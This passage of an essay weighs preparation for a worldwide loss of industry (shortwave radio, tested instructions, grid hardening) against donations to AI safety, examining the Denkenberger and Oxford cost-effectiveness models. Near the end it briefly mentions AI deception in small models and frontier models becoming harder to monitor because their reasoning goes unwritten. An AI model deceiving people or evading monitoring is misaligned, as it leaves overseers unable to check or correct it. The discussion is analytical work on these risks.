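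| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same but worse, plus biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

She thought the chance of extinction would rise above 50% only if the number of survivors fell to between 8,000 and 80,000. A population needs perhaps 100 to 1,000 people to keep enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth.

Part of her argument is that the few survivors of a great catastrophe would inherit leftover supplies, which she expected to last them between one and ten years. During that time they could learn to farm and fish. People without local knowledge can starve even where food is available. European explorers died in places where the local people were thriving, as the Franklin expedition did in the Arctic because its members could not hunt as the Inuit did. But one to two billion people today are probably subsistence farmers, and she estimated that more than 50 million of them would have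 the skills and resources to keep going.

She also calculated the chance that scattered groups of survivors would all die out. If eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group independently has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them do is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance rises to 45%, but this requires believing that a community the size of a small city would almost certainly die out.

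Rodriguez's figures depend mostly on the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. Even a 1% chance of something that killed every group at once, such as a disease that travelled with refugees, would make the chance of extinction at least 1%, however many groups there were. Rodriguez acknowledges that correlated fates would raise her figures. Still, a loss of industry is a mild case by her standards, since it leaves the climate and the soil as they were. Her conclusion that it would not directly kill everyone seems right, and Denkenberger and colleagues share it.

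The 16% and the 7% must therefore come mostly from other outcomes whose likelihood Rodriguez did not estimate in this analysis, such as survivors staying poor for centuries, falling under a permanent tyranny or suffering a second catastrophe.

### Whether survivors could rebuild

History gives some reason for confidence that civilisation would recover. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in a few years without ending European civilisation. After the Bronze Age kingdoms around the eastern Mediterranean fell, Greece lost writing for several centuries and then regained it. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, so it was not a one-off stroke of luck. Survivors of a modern collapse would also have advantages that the first farmers lacked, including better crops, books, refined metal in cities and landfills, and the knowledge that engines and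 antibiotics are possible.

The historical record is less reassuring about industry than about farming. The Industrial Revolution happened once, in one region, and spread by imitation. No society is known to have lost industry completely and rebuilt it without outside help. Past collapses were also regional, so neighbours preserved much of the knowledge that the collapsed society lost. Rodriguez notes that many societies collapsed and never recovered, but humanity carried on because it consisted of many separate groups. Today those groups depend on one another far more. Luke Kemp, a researcher on societal collapse, has compared civilisation to a ladder whose rungs fall away as people climb, so that a fall from high up may be fatal even though earlier falls were not.

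Denkenberger and colleagues list three reasons why civilisation might not recover. One is that people have already used up the most accessible fossil fuels and ores. Metals are less of a problem than fuel, because most of the metal ever mined is still above ground, while the fuel has been burned. Much of the shallow coal that powered early industry is gone, and much of the remaining oil lies under the sea or deep underground. William MacAskill, who argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that recovery is likely, also considers coal depletion a serious concern. However, survivors could use hand tools to dig coal from the large seams exposed by today's open-cast mines, and they could also use charcoal, wood gas and water power. Scarce fuel would probably slow a second industrial revolution rather than prevent it, although this would be less certain if people kept burning accessible coal for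 another century.

Climate change could also hinder recovery. Farming developed during about 10,000 years of unusually stable climate, and the future may be less stable. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* reports on an assessment of 16 tipping elements, parts of the climate system where change becomes self-sustaining past some threshold. Six are likely to tip at 1.5–2°C of warming, including the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica, which would flood coasts and disrupt harvests. But a loss of industry would also stop most emissions, and people have long farmed in climates as different as those of Norway and southern India. An unstable climate would badly hurt particular regions, but it seems unlikely to prevent recovery in all of them for ever.

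Knowledge could also disappear for good. Books would survive in thousands of libraries, but digital files would be unreadable without electricity, and much practical skill exists only in people now working. If nobody cast an engine block for sixty years, nobody alive would have done it. Survivors would have to relearn the skill from manuals and broken engines, though that is still easier than inventing the engine. Denkenberger and colleagues also suggest that trauma, and the kind of people who survive, could make such losses permanent, but they offer no evidence on how likely this is.

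A long decline would leave humanity exposed to other dangers, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano eruption, that an industrial society might survive but a scattered one might not. Our species' history puts a rough limit on this risk, since we have existed for about 300,000 years, nearly all of them without farming or industry. If natural disasters had had a 0.1% chance of wiping us out each century, our chance of lasting this long would have been about 5%. The true rate is therefore probably below 0.1% a century, even allowing for the fact that we could only observe a history in which we survived. At that rate, a thousand-year dark age would add at most about one percentage point to the risk of extinction. Natural disasters therefore matter to this argument only if the decline lasts for many thousands of years.

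These points make recovery likely, but nobody could be 99.9% sure of it. The doubts about fuel and lost skills concern an unprecedented event, and recovery would start badly, with only four months of food for eight billion people.

### Lasting harm without a failed recovery

Humanity might rebuild and still end up with a worse future. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest that the trauma of the catastrophe could make later catastrophes, such as global totalitarianism, more likely. Frightened people may accept a ruler who promises food and order. A government with modern surveillance and weapons, and no rival left to defeat it, might then last far longer than past dictatorships.

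War could come sooner than that. The loss would hit countries unequally, and some would keep their nuclear weapons after losing the means to feed their people. A war over farmland or food stores could kill many who had survived the blackout, and its smoke could block the sun. This would happen when stocks were empty and no country could help another.

Values could also change for the worse. People who had lived through years of scarcity might become more willing to treat strangers as threats, and might pass this on. Such attitudes ordinarily fade over generations, but they would become permanent if an advanced AI built to serve them took control while they were still widespread. Denkenberger and colleagues raise this possibility but note that a loss of industry would delay advanced AI by a long time, and the bad values might have faded by then. This outcome is more plausible after a loss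 of only a tenth of industry, because the rest of the world could carry on building AI while people were still afraid.

All these effects can also go in the other direction. After the Second World War, the victors created the United Nations, and West Germany and Japan became stable democracies. A society that had nearly starved might take catastrophic risks more seriously than ours does. The indirect routes count as a loss only if bad changes are more likely or larger than good ones. That seems reasonable, because peace, trade and tolerance are easier to sustain when people have enough to eat. But the net effect is smaller than the possible harms alone, and nobody has measured it.

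### Why 16%, 7% and 0.1% are all possible answers

An example with invented probabilities shows what each figure implies about recovery. Suppose that half of all worldwide losses of industry led to a loss of civilisation, and that lasting harm came only from a failure to recover. For the average loss to be 16%, civilisation would have to fail to recover about one time in three. For 7%, it would be about one time in seven. A reader who expects recovery to fail one time in 500 would get 0.1%.

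The choice greatly affects the comparison with AI safety. Replacing 16% with 0.1% divides the value of preparing for a worldwide loss by 160, and replacing 7% with 0.1% divides it by 70. Denkenberger and colleagues tested which inputs most affected their results for preparation. The two estimates of long-term loss ranked first in the poll model, but the cost of the programme mattered more in Sandberg's model.

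The evidence doesn't settle the matter, but it counts against both 16% and 0.1%. A one-in-three chance of failing to recover is hard to reconcile with the number of people who would survive and the resources they would have, so 16% is plausible only if tyranny, war or worse values add a lot to the risk. An estimate of 0.1% leaves almost no room for those harms. If a worldwide collapse had a one-in-ten chance of making the whole future a tenth worse, the expected loss from that alone would be 1%. One to a few percent seems easier to defend, but this is a judgement about events that have never happened, and a reasonable person could choose a figure outside that range.

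### The dispute over a tenth of industry

The two models differ much more on the smaller event, the loss of a tenth of world industry. In the poll model, this loss reduces long-term value by 13% on average, nearly as much as losing all industry would, while in the Sandberg model it has very little effect. Combined with the yearly probabilities, the poll model's estimate makes the smaller event the greater danger.

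| Event and model | Mean chance per year | Long-term value lost if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide loss, poll model | 0.3% | 16% | 0.05% |
| Worldwide loss, Sandberg model | 0.09% | 7% | 0.006% |
| Loss of a tenth, poll model | 3% | 13% | 0.4% |
| Loss of a tenth, Sandberg model | 0.4% | 0.03% | 0.0001% |

The last row needs caution because the 2021 study is inconsistent about Sandberg's average loss. Its text gives 0.4%, but the range in its table of inputs, 0.001% to 0.1%, implies an average of about 0.03%. Only the lower figure fits the study's finding that, in his model, preparing for the smaller event is worth about a thirtieth as much as preparing for the larger one. In the poll model, preparing for either event is worth about the same, because preparation removes a smaller share of the harm when only a tenth of industry stops.

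Denkenberger and colleagues took the 13% from a survey that asked researchers on global catastrophes about the long-term harm from a 10% shortfall in the world's food, rather than from a loss of industry. They reasoned that a region with a tenth of the world's industry might also grow a good share of its crops, so the loss of that industry could coincide with a food shortfall. *Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food to Address Agricultural Catastrophes Globally* (Denkenberger, Pearce and colleagues, 2016) estimates that a shortfall of this size could kill about 500 million people, mostly those who could no longer afford food. Instability could then spread, and Denkenberger and colleagues mention full-scale nuclear war as one possible result.

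The substitution is weak, as Denkenberger and colleagues partly concede. If the blackout hit rich countries, then to survive, people there would have to stop feeding grain to animals. This could reduce world demand for food by about as much as the harvest had fallen, leaving no worldwide shortfall. A blackout in a region that imports most of its food would reduce the harvest even less.

Sandberg's low figure makes sense if most lasting harm comes from a failure to recover. With nine-tenths of industry still running, the rest of the world could send transformers, fuel and food, and no knowledge would be lost. The closest precedent is the Second World War, which wrecked the industry of Germany, Japan and much of the western Soviet Union. All three had rebuilt within about fifteen years. But the war also produced nuclear weapons and the rivalry that drove their build-up, which is the kind of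 indirect harm the poll model's figure is meant to include. This is evidence that 0.03% may be too low, but it hardly supports a figure as high as 13%.

The poll model's figures are harder to believe when extended over time. An expected loss of 0.4% a year, continued for a century, would remove about a third of everything humanity could achieve, through regional blackouts alone. The Sandberg figures imply a loss of about 0.01% over the same century. Anyone who finds a third far too high has to lower the 3% yearly chance, the 13%, or both. The 13% is borrowed and has less direct support than the 3%.

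## What preparation consists of, what it costs and how much it would help

Denkenberger and colleagues propose spending about $30 million on backup radio, tested instructions and government plans to reduce the estimated losses of 16% and 7%. This could help only by getting people to make better use of what they already have, because the money would not buy any food, fuel or spare transformers.

### A radio network for the first days

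After a worldwide blackout, most people would not know how far it extended, how long it would last or whether anyone was in charge. The network would first need to broadcast, quickly, that there is a plan and that people need not panic. Shortwave radio suits this because the upper atmosphere bends its signals back to the ground, so a station can reach across an ocean without cables or satellites.

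Ten large two-way stations would send the messages to about 4,000 smaller receivers, each connected to a laptop and a printer. All the equipment would have its own backup power and stay unplugged from the grid, so that an electromagnetic pulse could not reach it through the power lines. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that this would cost $5 million and that 80% of the world's people would be within about 40 kilometres of a receiver, a day's journey without motor vehicles. That is roughly 1.6 million people per receiver, so nearly everyone would get the messages second-hand.

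The estimate leaves out radios that people already own. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that about 1.5 million amateurs worldwide may have shortwave stations. If one in a hundred kept a set unplugged with a charged battery, that would add 15,000 stations to the 4,000 receivers. Ordinary broadcasting could also help. *Broadcasting for public warning, disaster mitigation and relief* (2017), a report by the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, describes radio and television as the public's main source of critical information in disasters, partly because so many people have a receiver. A few broadcasters with protected transmitters and stored fuel could directly reach anyone with a working car radio.

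The first broadcasts would be one-way, but in the following months towns would need to report back as plans went wrong. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest collecting undamaged radios and generators for two-way contact between cities, and using riders or heliographs (mirrors that flash messages with sunlight) over shorter distances.

The $5 million may be too low for a network that does all this. Morgan Rivers, of the ALLFED team, has outlined one with about a dozen central stations, several hundred two-way regional stations with trained operators, and a few thousand receivers. Rivers expects building and shipping to cost $2 million to $10 million, but estimates the total at tens to hundreds of millions, depending on how densely the network covers the world.

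### What people would need to know

The instructions would start with water, because people can live for weeks without food but only a few days without water. People would need to fill every container, including cleaned bathtubs, while the water towers still hold water, and add bleach to keep it safe for a limited time. After that they would have to boil water or heat it in the sun until the germs die. Other instructions would cover keeping warm, building wood stoves, and making hand tools and animal-drawn farm tools from scrap. Open Source Ecology, a project that publishes blueprints for essential equipment, has already done some of this work.

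Denkenberger and colleagues want to test all the instructions on people with no relevant training and then rewrite them. This is probably the most useful part of the programme, because the people who need a leaflet on ploughing with an ox are those who have never done it, such as office workers, and they may not be able to follow one.

Governments would also have to plan where people should go, based on shelter and water in the first days and on food soon afterwards. Mapping software could find the cheapest arrangement, but regions with food would have to agree in advance to take in people from elsewhere. Denkenberger and colleagues think this might cost $1 million to $30 million, the range they use for planning how to feed people without sunlight. Even $30 million is only about $160,000 per country, which is enough to write a plan but hardly enough to negotiate one that frightened provincial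 governments would honour.

A slow disaster would give planners more time to act. In the pandemic scenario, small blackouts come before the large one, so governments and search engines could tell people about two days in advance to store water and eat less. Officials could then move people from cities to the countryside, where they would be closer to food and could help harvest crops.

### Farming and transport without industry

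Denkenberger and colleagues assume that farms without industry would produce about 1.3 tonnes of dry food per hectare per year, as farms did before industrialisation. That is enough to feed six or seven people. The world has about 1.5 billion hectares of cropland, so the harvest could feed about 10 billion people if none of it was wasted, saved for seed or fed to animals. That would leave little to spare, because the population is above eight billion.

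Modern knowledge would help raise the yield. Farmers could burn wood from landfills and spread the ash, which contains phosphorus and potassium. Peas, beans and peanuts would add nitrogen to the soil. Farmers could also replace less productive crops with potatoes, yams and others that produce many calories per hectare. People could clear new land without chainsaws by girdling trees, which means cutting a ring of bark from each trunk. The trees die and dry out over a year or so, and people then burn them where they stand. Denkenberger told his London workshop that these measures together could feed everyone several times over.

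That may be true after several years, but stored food would last about four months, and nobody could plant a girdled forest in the first year. The first harvest would depend on existing fields, the available seed and the skill of the people farming. Denkenberger and colleagues list as future work a search for any experiments on how much food first-time farmers produce by hand. They also don't know how quickly people could make enough tools, or whether improved crop varieties would survive without the seed industry.

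For transport, the original plan relies on ships refitted with sails and on animals. Cattle would pull railway wagons one at a time. A horse or cow could also pull an ordinary car, which would move people much more efficiently than walking, and the animal would eat grass, which people can't eat.

Denkenberger has since become more hopeful about engines. In a proposal on the funding site Manifund, he says he first expected a return to animal power, then learned how people had run vehicles on wood gas in the Second World War. They heated wood chips in a tank attached to the vehicle and burned the gas in the engine. According to Make:'s *Lost Knowledge*, a petrol engine needs almost no changes, but the equipment is heavy and bulky and the driver has to carry the wood. If wood gas could power enough tractors and lorries, harvests would fall less and food could travel further. Most tractors have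 diesel engines, though, which are harder to convert.

### Grid hardening and food stockpiles

Preventing the blackout would be better than coping with it. Grid hardening protects transformers, control systems and other equipment from solar storms, electromagnetic pulses and attacks. Denkenberger and colleagues take a cost of about $20 billion for the United States from 2014 testimony to Congress and scale it up to about $100 billion for the world.

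| Measure | Cost | What it protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial-loss preparation | $30–50 million | Effects of a loss of industry from any cause | Largely untested, and the blackout still happens |
| Hardening the US grid | $20 billion | Solar storms and nuclear pulses | Cyber attacks cost extra, and pandemics remain |
| Hardening all grids | $100 billion | The same, worldwide | The same |
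| A year's food for everyone | Trillions of dollars | Hunger from any cause, for a year | Takes years to build up |

Judged only on long-term value, hardening achieves much less per dollar than preparation. If it removed all the long-term harm, it would achieve 2.5 times as much as preparation in the poll model, at more than 3,000 times the cost, and about 33 times as much in the Sandberg model, at 2,000 times the cost. But hardening would also save many lives and most of the economy, so governments and electricity companies have good reasons to pay for it whatever they think about the distant future. A donor would be more likely to pay for a campaign for stricter rules, which would cost far less than the equipment. Denkenberger and colleagues did not estimate the value of such a campaign.

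The price also depends on how much protection is enough, and experts disagree about that. The Electric Power Research Institute, the American utilities' research body, tested how well the relays that protect power lines withstand the fastest part of a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, and recommended ways to limit the damage. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force (2019), a group of American defence specialists, praised the tests but warned that following the recommendations would leave large transformers, generators and communications vulnerable.

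Regulation has been slow. According to Open Philanthropy, a bill to make American power companies protect their equipment against solar storms had not reached a vote by July 2013, and the industry's standards body had a detailed draft standard by May 2015. The federal regulator approved the standard in 2016. In Europe, a report on how grids recover from natural disasters, summarised by PreventionWeb, recommended a shift away from "asset hardening" and found that recovery time depends partly on whether other infrastructure still works. This gives some support to planning for recovery as well as prevention, though not for an event on this scale.

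Stockpiling food is the other obvious answer. A group at Denkenberger's workshop estimated that 300 kilograms of rice would feed one person for a year. For everyone alive, that comes to about 2.4 billion tonnes, most of a year's world grain harvest. Buying it quickly would raise prices and worsen hunger now, so the stockpile would take many years to build. It would also run out if industry stayed down for more than a year. A smaller reserve might still be worth having, because the programme does nothing to fill the gap between when stored food runs out and the next harvest.

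### The figures in the two models

| Input | Poll model | Sandberg model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, 5th to 95th percentile | $10–70 million | $5–150 million |
| Cost, mean | $30 million | $50 million |
| Protection period, 5th to 95th percentile | 10–50 years | 5–50 years |
| Protection period, mean | 25 years | 20 years |
| Long-term harm prevented, worldwide loss, mean | 40% | 3% |
| Long-term harm prevented, loss of a tenth, mean | 12% | 5% |

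The median cost is about $27 million in both models, and Sandberg's mean is higher only because he allows for a large overrun. The same cost covers both sizes of event because nobody can predict which region would lose its industry.

The estimates of how long the protection would last are also close. Shortwave radios have few moving parts and can last for decades, and instructions for making a plough don't go out of date. Sandberg gives a shorter period because he is more cautious about the equipment. His caution seems right, since laptops, batteries and printer ink last only a few years in storage. Someone would also have to keep training new officials. Denkenberger and colleagues say that part of the budget could pay for testing, repairs and training, but even the full $30 million, spread over 25 years, is only $1.2 million a year for the whole world.

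### Why the estimates of harm prevented differ so much

Denkenberger and colleagues calculated the 40% from two estimates in the conference poll. The audience estimated the long-term loss with current preparation and with about $30 million more spent on preparation.

The answer scale was very coarse. People chose between less than 0.1%, 0.1–1%, 1–10% and 10–100%, and the model represents each range by a single value near its geometric mean, so the top two ranges became 30% and 3%. Someone who thought preparation would cut the loss from 12% to 9% would count as expecting a fall from 30% to 3%. Someone who expected a fall from 90% to 11% would count as expecting no improvement. If a quarter of the audience moved from the top range to the next one, that alone would cut the average loss by about 40%. The poll is reasonable evidence that the audience expected preparation to help, but it is a poor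 measure of how much they expected it to help.

Sandberg estimated the reduction directly, at 1% to 5%. His other answers suggest that he doubted whether help would reach people. He credited ALLFED's past work with a reduction of only 0.004%, against 0.1% in the poll model, because he gave more weight to scenarios in which communications fail. He also thought preparation would work better after the loss of a tenth of industry, when other countries could send aid. The poll model has the opposite pattern, on the reasoning that preparation adds less if outside aid is coming anyway. Both arguments make sense, and which effect is larger would depend on how much of the aid got through.

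Moderate disagreement about each step can also produce a large gap. Suppose that preparation helps only if the message arrives, people follow it, the instructions work and local order holds. All four steps succeed 41% of the time if each has an 80% chance of success, but less than 3% of the time if each has a 40% chance.

Participants in Denkenberger's workshop raised doubts about most of these steps. One group wondered whether people could or would follow the instructions, and thought the instructions would work much better where local government still functioned. It also feared that many city dwellers would die before food reached them, even if there was enough in total. Another group noticed how little money there was per person and proposed training farmers who could then train others.

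These doubts make 40% hard to accept for a programme that costs less than half a cent per person and whose main claims nobody has tested. Sandberg's 3% seems more accurate, although a few well-run trials could justify a higher figure. Combining each percentage with its model's estimate of the loss implies that, if industry stopped worldwide, preparation would save about 6.4% of long-term value in the poll model and about 0.2% in the Sandberg model.

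### What researchers have tested since 2021

Two experiments have tested equipment that people might need. In *Repurposed Ovens for Space Heating Following Global Catastrophic Infrastructure Loss* (2025), Jose, Raxworthy and colleagues turned an electric kitchen oven into a wood stove that gave 2.6 kilowatts of heat, about as much as a large plug-in heater. According to an earlier version by Williams, *Be clever or be cold*, the team used tools and materials likely to be available after a collapse and burned pine in a university fire laboratory. In *Wood gasification in catastrophes* (2025), Williams, Croft and colleagues modified a 2004 Ford Falcon to drive a woodchipper. They wanted to find out whether cars could generate electricity from wood gas while also chipping the wood used as fuel.

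Both experiments are useful, but mechanical engineers ran them, and the programme depends on what untrained people could do. Nobody has yet run the most important experiments, in which city dwellers would make tools and grow food from printed instructions.

Researchers have done more work on simulations. *Wood Gasification* models how fast people could install gas equipment on vehicles, and compares the fuel available with what food production and transport would need. In its review of 2025, ALLFED describes a model of nuclear war between the United States and Russia in which the weapons destroy 3% of the world's industrial infrastructure, but broken supply chains could cut industrial output by 25%. Other studies estimate how much food people could grow with draught animals during a nuclear winter, and whether there would be enough protective equipment to keep essential staff at work in an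 extreme pandemic. Such models help people understand the disaster and what is physically possible, but they can't test whether people would follow a plan.

The radio network is still a plan. In a funding appeal in late 2025, ALLFED listed designing backup communication and transport systems among the work it would do with more money. It also asked for about $30,000 to continue student projects on converting cars. ALLFED had halved its budget and cut its team that year after a main funder reduced its support. Most of the cheap first steps were therefore still unfunded.

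Governments have done little so far. ALLFED reports collaborations with federal bodies in Australia, a policy circular for Southeast Asia, work in Brazil and contacts with Japanese policymakers. It describes "tangible progress" on institutional plans, but names no country that has adopted a national plan for a loss of industry.

### Bates's objection to the cost

Alex Bates (2023), a specialist in cost-effectiveness analysis, raised a similar doubt when he evaluated *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* for The Unjournal. The paper estimated that about $86 million of research and planning would prevent roughly 40% of the long-term harm from a full-scale nuclear war. Bates called this "prima facie absurd". As he understood it, the money would pay for inventing the foods, and the paper assumed that people could then produce them when needed with only a little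 further training. He could find no allowance for spreading the knowledge or buying raw materials, and the model seemed to assume that food distribution would survive the war.

Denkenberger and colleagues replied that the $86 million covered only spending before the disaster. But they agreed that the figure was probably too low and said they had since raised their estimate.

Part of the objection does not apply to industrial-loss preparation, because the budget includes a way to spread the knowledge, and people would make the tools from scrap instead of depending on factories to produce an unfamiliar food. The rest of the objection is stronger here. In the poll model, preparation gets the same 40% for about a third of the money, in a disaster where phones, lorries and water pumps have stopped. The concession was about the food programme, so it does not prove that $30 million is too low for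 this one. Rivers's estimate for the radio network is a more direct reason to think it is. If the whole programme cost $300 million, each dollar would do a tenth as much good in the poll model and a sixth as much in the Sandberg model.

Sandberg already assumes that the programme would usually achieve little, so the objection hardly affects his 3% figure. The figure could still be too high if governments wrote plans and then ignored them.

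### Could a backup plan weaken prevention?

Moral hazard would arise if, for example, a government put off hardening the grid because it believed its citizens could live through a long blackout. Denkenberger and colleagues point out that the effect could also go the other way, since terrorists who wanted to destroy civilisation might not attack if they knew that it would survive. In the poll model, moral hazard can therefore change the programme's effectiveness by about 3% in either direction, with an average of zero. The Sandberg model leaves it out.

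Moral hazard would matter more if preparation prevented less of the harm. If preparation prevents 40% of the harm, the chance of a collapse would have to rise by two-thirds, say from 0.3% to 0.5% a year, to cancel the benefit. If it prevents only 3%, a rise of about 3% would be enough, for example from 0.09% to 0.093% a year. Moral hazard is therefore a greater threat to the case for preparation in the Sandberg model, which sets moral hazard to zero.

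Even so, a rise of 3% seems unlikely at the proposed scale. Power companies harden their equipment because of regulations and the cost of outages, and a few thousand stored radios would change neither. The deterrent effect is probably also small, because a state that attacks an enemy's grid wants to cripple it for a few months and has no need to end civilisation. Moral hazard would be more serious if governments advertised a large national programme as a substitute for protecting the grid.

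## How the value of money spent on AI safety is estimated

In both the poll model and the Sandberg model, Denkenberger and colleagues use the same estimate of the value of a dollar spent on AI safety. That estimate comes from a model that volunteers in Oxford built in 2017, before large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots.

### A model built to give away £10,000

The Oxford Prioritisation Project met from January to May 2017 to decide where £10,000 would do the most good. Four of its nine members dropped out, and the group developed its quantitative models in the last few weeks. In *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review*, Sittler and Jacob L, who ran the project, call these models "extremely speculative" but also consider them the project's most useful research. One model estimated the value of donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked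 mainly on the mathematical theory of safe AI. The group gave the money to the careers charity 80,000 Hours instead.

The AI safety model has four steps, which estimate how much value the future holds, how likely AI is to cause human extinction, how much one more safety researcher reduces that risk, and how much a researcher costs. The third step uses work by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey, who were both at the Future of Humanity Institute. Denkenberger and his co-authors don't need the first step because they measure losses as percentages. They adopted the model because they knew of no other credible public model of how AI safety affects the long-term future.

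### What one more researcher achieves

*Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* gives the inputs, which are slightly more favourable to AI safety than those in the 2021 study.

| Input | 5th to 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk from all causes over the next 100 years | 2.3–38% | 16% |
| Share of that risk that comes from AI | 6.4–58% | 26% |
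| Existential risk from AI, estimated directly | 0.8–20% | 8% |
| Safety researchers by the time dangerous AI arrives | 90–1,000 | 500 |
| Share of AI catastrophes averted by doubling all safety work | 0.1–10% | 3% |
| Researchers eventually gained by adding one now | 0.75–5 | 2.3 |
| Cost of a researcher for a whole career | $3–10 million | $6 million |

The first three inputs give the risk from AI. Multiplying 16% by 26% gives about 4%, and the direct estimate is 8%. The authors give two-thirds of the weight to the first method because splitting the question into two steps forces more thought. The weighted average is a little over 5%. They treat an AI catastrophe as the loss of all long-term value, so that average is also the share of long-term value at stake.

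The value per dollar is then:

**AI risk × share averted by doubling the work ÷ number of researchers × 1.4 × researchers gained ÷ cost per career**

Suppose the field would have 500 researchers, and another 500 would avert 3% of the AI catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Each newcomer would then avert 0.006% on average. With logarithmic returns, the first newcomer averts about 1.4 times the average. This person also attracts others, which brings the number of researchers added to 2.3 in the end. One recruit therefore averts about 0.02% of AI catastrophes. The risk of an AI catastrophe is about 5%, so this protects about one part in 100,000 of long-term value. Dividing by $6 million gives 1.7×10⁻¹² of long-term value per dollar.

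Two of these choices favour AI safety. The model leaves out the salaries of the extra researchers whom a recruit attracts. It also counts AI risk over a century, but gives preparation for industrial loss credit for only 20 to 25 years. The paper justifies the longer period partly on the grounds that a new safety researcher brings a whole career of work.

The 3% estimate is the weakest input. Its range spans a factor of 100, and because the distribution is lognormal, half of the simulated values are below 1%.

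### Two basis points per billion dollars

For the 2021 study, Denkenberger and colleagues raised the assumed cost of a researcher, chose better-behaved distributions and dropped one method of calculation. They also used the contribution of the next researcher hired instead of the average researcher's. These changes roughly doubled the estimated value of AI safety but made it much less certain, because the remaining method had a far wider range than the one dropped.

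Most of the doubling must have come from the choice of method and the shape of the distributions, and none came from new evidence about AI. *Quant model for AI safety donations* puts the Oxford project's cost per researcher at about $1.8 million, so raising it to $6 million would by itself cut the value by two-thirds. Switching to the next researcher adds back only about 40%.

Once the field has spent $3 billion (equivalent to 500 careers at $6 million each), the next dollar is estimated to protect a fraction of long-term value between 8×10⁻¹⁵ and 5×10⁻¹². The geometric midpoint is 2×10⁻¹³. At that rate, a billion dollars would protect 0.02%, or 2 basis points. The full range is 0.08 to 50 basis points per billion dollars, so removing one basis point of existential risk could cost between $20 million and $12.5 billion, with a midpoint of $500 million.

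The midpoint understates the expected value. If the output is roughly lognormal, its mean is about 14 basis points per billion, seven times the midpoint. A donor who maximises expected value should use the mean. The midpoint is still useful for comparing models, as long as one model's midpoint isn't compared with another's mean.

### The inputs in 2026

In 2021 Denkenberger and colleagues could still describe existing AI as generally limited to one specific task, such as playing the quiz game Jeopardy!. Nobody could test a safety method on a system that resembled the dangerous kind, and donations mostly paid for people to think about systems that did not yet exist. A donor today can also pay for experiments on capable models, tools that monitor them, computing time or campaigns for new laws. The Oxford model measures everything in research careers and has no input for most of these uses,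 so it can't serve as a current estimate, even with new numbers. Changing the numbers does show whether the old estimate is likely to be too high or too low.

The risk from AI is the simplest input to change, because the value of AI safety rises in proportion to it. Published estimates run from well under 1% to 25% or more. Replacing the model's 5% with 25% would make AI safety about five times as valuable per dollar, and using 0.4% would make it about a thirteenth as valuable. However, people often expect a catastrophe because they think the problem is very hard to solve. Someone who raises the risk for that reason should probably also lower the 3%, which the model treats as unrelated to the risk.

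The model also assumes careers longer than the time left before AGI. According to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a critical account, Open Philanthropy's thinking in 2020 centred on a median date for AGI about 30 years away. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), by a first-year university student, assumes that AGI arrives around 2033. A student who graduates in 2029 would then have only 3.6 working years.

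A shorter career of ten years at $150,000 a year would cost $1.5 million, a quarter of the model's $6 million, which would make each dollar four times as valuable if salaries were the main expense. But a recruit would also have less time to attract and train others. If the number of researchers gained fell from 2.3 to one, more than half of that increase would disappear. The best use of the money also depends on how soon human-level AI arrives. The Global Priorities Project, in proposing an early model of this kind, argued that direct safety work is preferable if human-level AI is near, and that theory and building up the field matter more if it is distant.

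The growth of the field's staff and funding pushes the estimate down. The student cites a September 2025 count of about 1,100 full-time staff at 113 organisations, already above the model's 95th percentile. If 2,500 people instead of 500 were working on safety when dangerous AI arrived, each would avert a fifth as much. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) alone expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026 (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026), so the assumption that the field has spent $3 billion in total will soon be too low, if it isn't already.

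### Does more safety work reduce the risk?

Nobody has measured how much doubling the work on AI safety would help. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* assumes 5%, based on a forum commenter's suggestion of 5–10%, and its author says the figure has no empirical basis. This guess is newer than the Oxford model's 3% but no better supported.

There is some evidence that money can buy useful results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues used AI agents as safety researchers, and the agents reduced measurable failures such as deception in small models. If such methods worked on the most capable systems, a donor could pay for computing time without waiting years for new researchers to train, which would raise the value of the next dollar, perhaps by a lot. But failures that researchers can define and measure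 in a small model are the easiest kind to fix, and the catastrophe in the Oxford model would more likely come from a failure that nobody had recognised.

AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models, the most capable ones, are becoming harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. This makes earlier work on reading that reasoning less useful. New work isn't necessarily worth less, since a replacement for the failing method would be very valuable. But the finding is evidence against the assumption that safety work simply accumulates. Some of what donors paid for in the past may stop working as AI systems change, and the model used to estimate the value of donations doesn't account for that.

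Safety work could also do harm, but the model allows only a positive effect from doubling it. Commenters on the student's estimate argue that past research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. *When is AI safety research harmful* describes how research could also lead a company to release a dangerous system. The company may accept far more risk than is good for humanity because it would bear only part of the loss. Suppose it will release a system once the risk of catastrophe falls below 10%. If research cuts the risk from 15% to 9%, the company releases a system it would otherwise have held back, and the world faces a 9% risk instead of none. The argument is weaker if a less careful competitor would have released a similar system anyway.

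One of these commenters cites the default settings for a small AI safety project in a cost-effectiveness tool from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Under these settings, the project has a 96.4% chance of no effect and, if it has one, a 70% chance that the effect is good. If good and bad effects were equally large, the harm would cancel about two-fifths of the benefit. This reduction is substantial but much smaller than the disagreement over the risk itself. Under the same assumption, a donor who thought harm as likely as benefit would have no reason to fund the project.

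### Later estimates in a common unit

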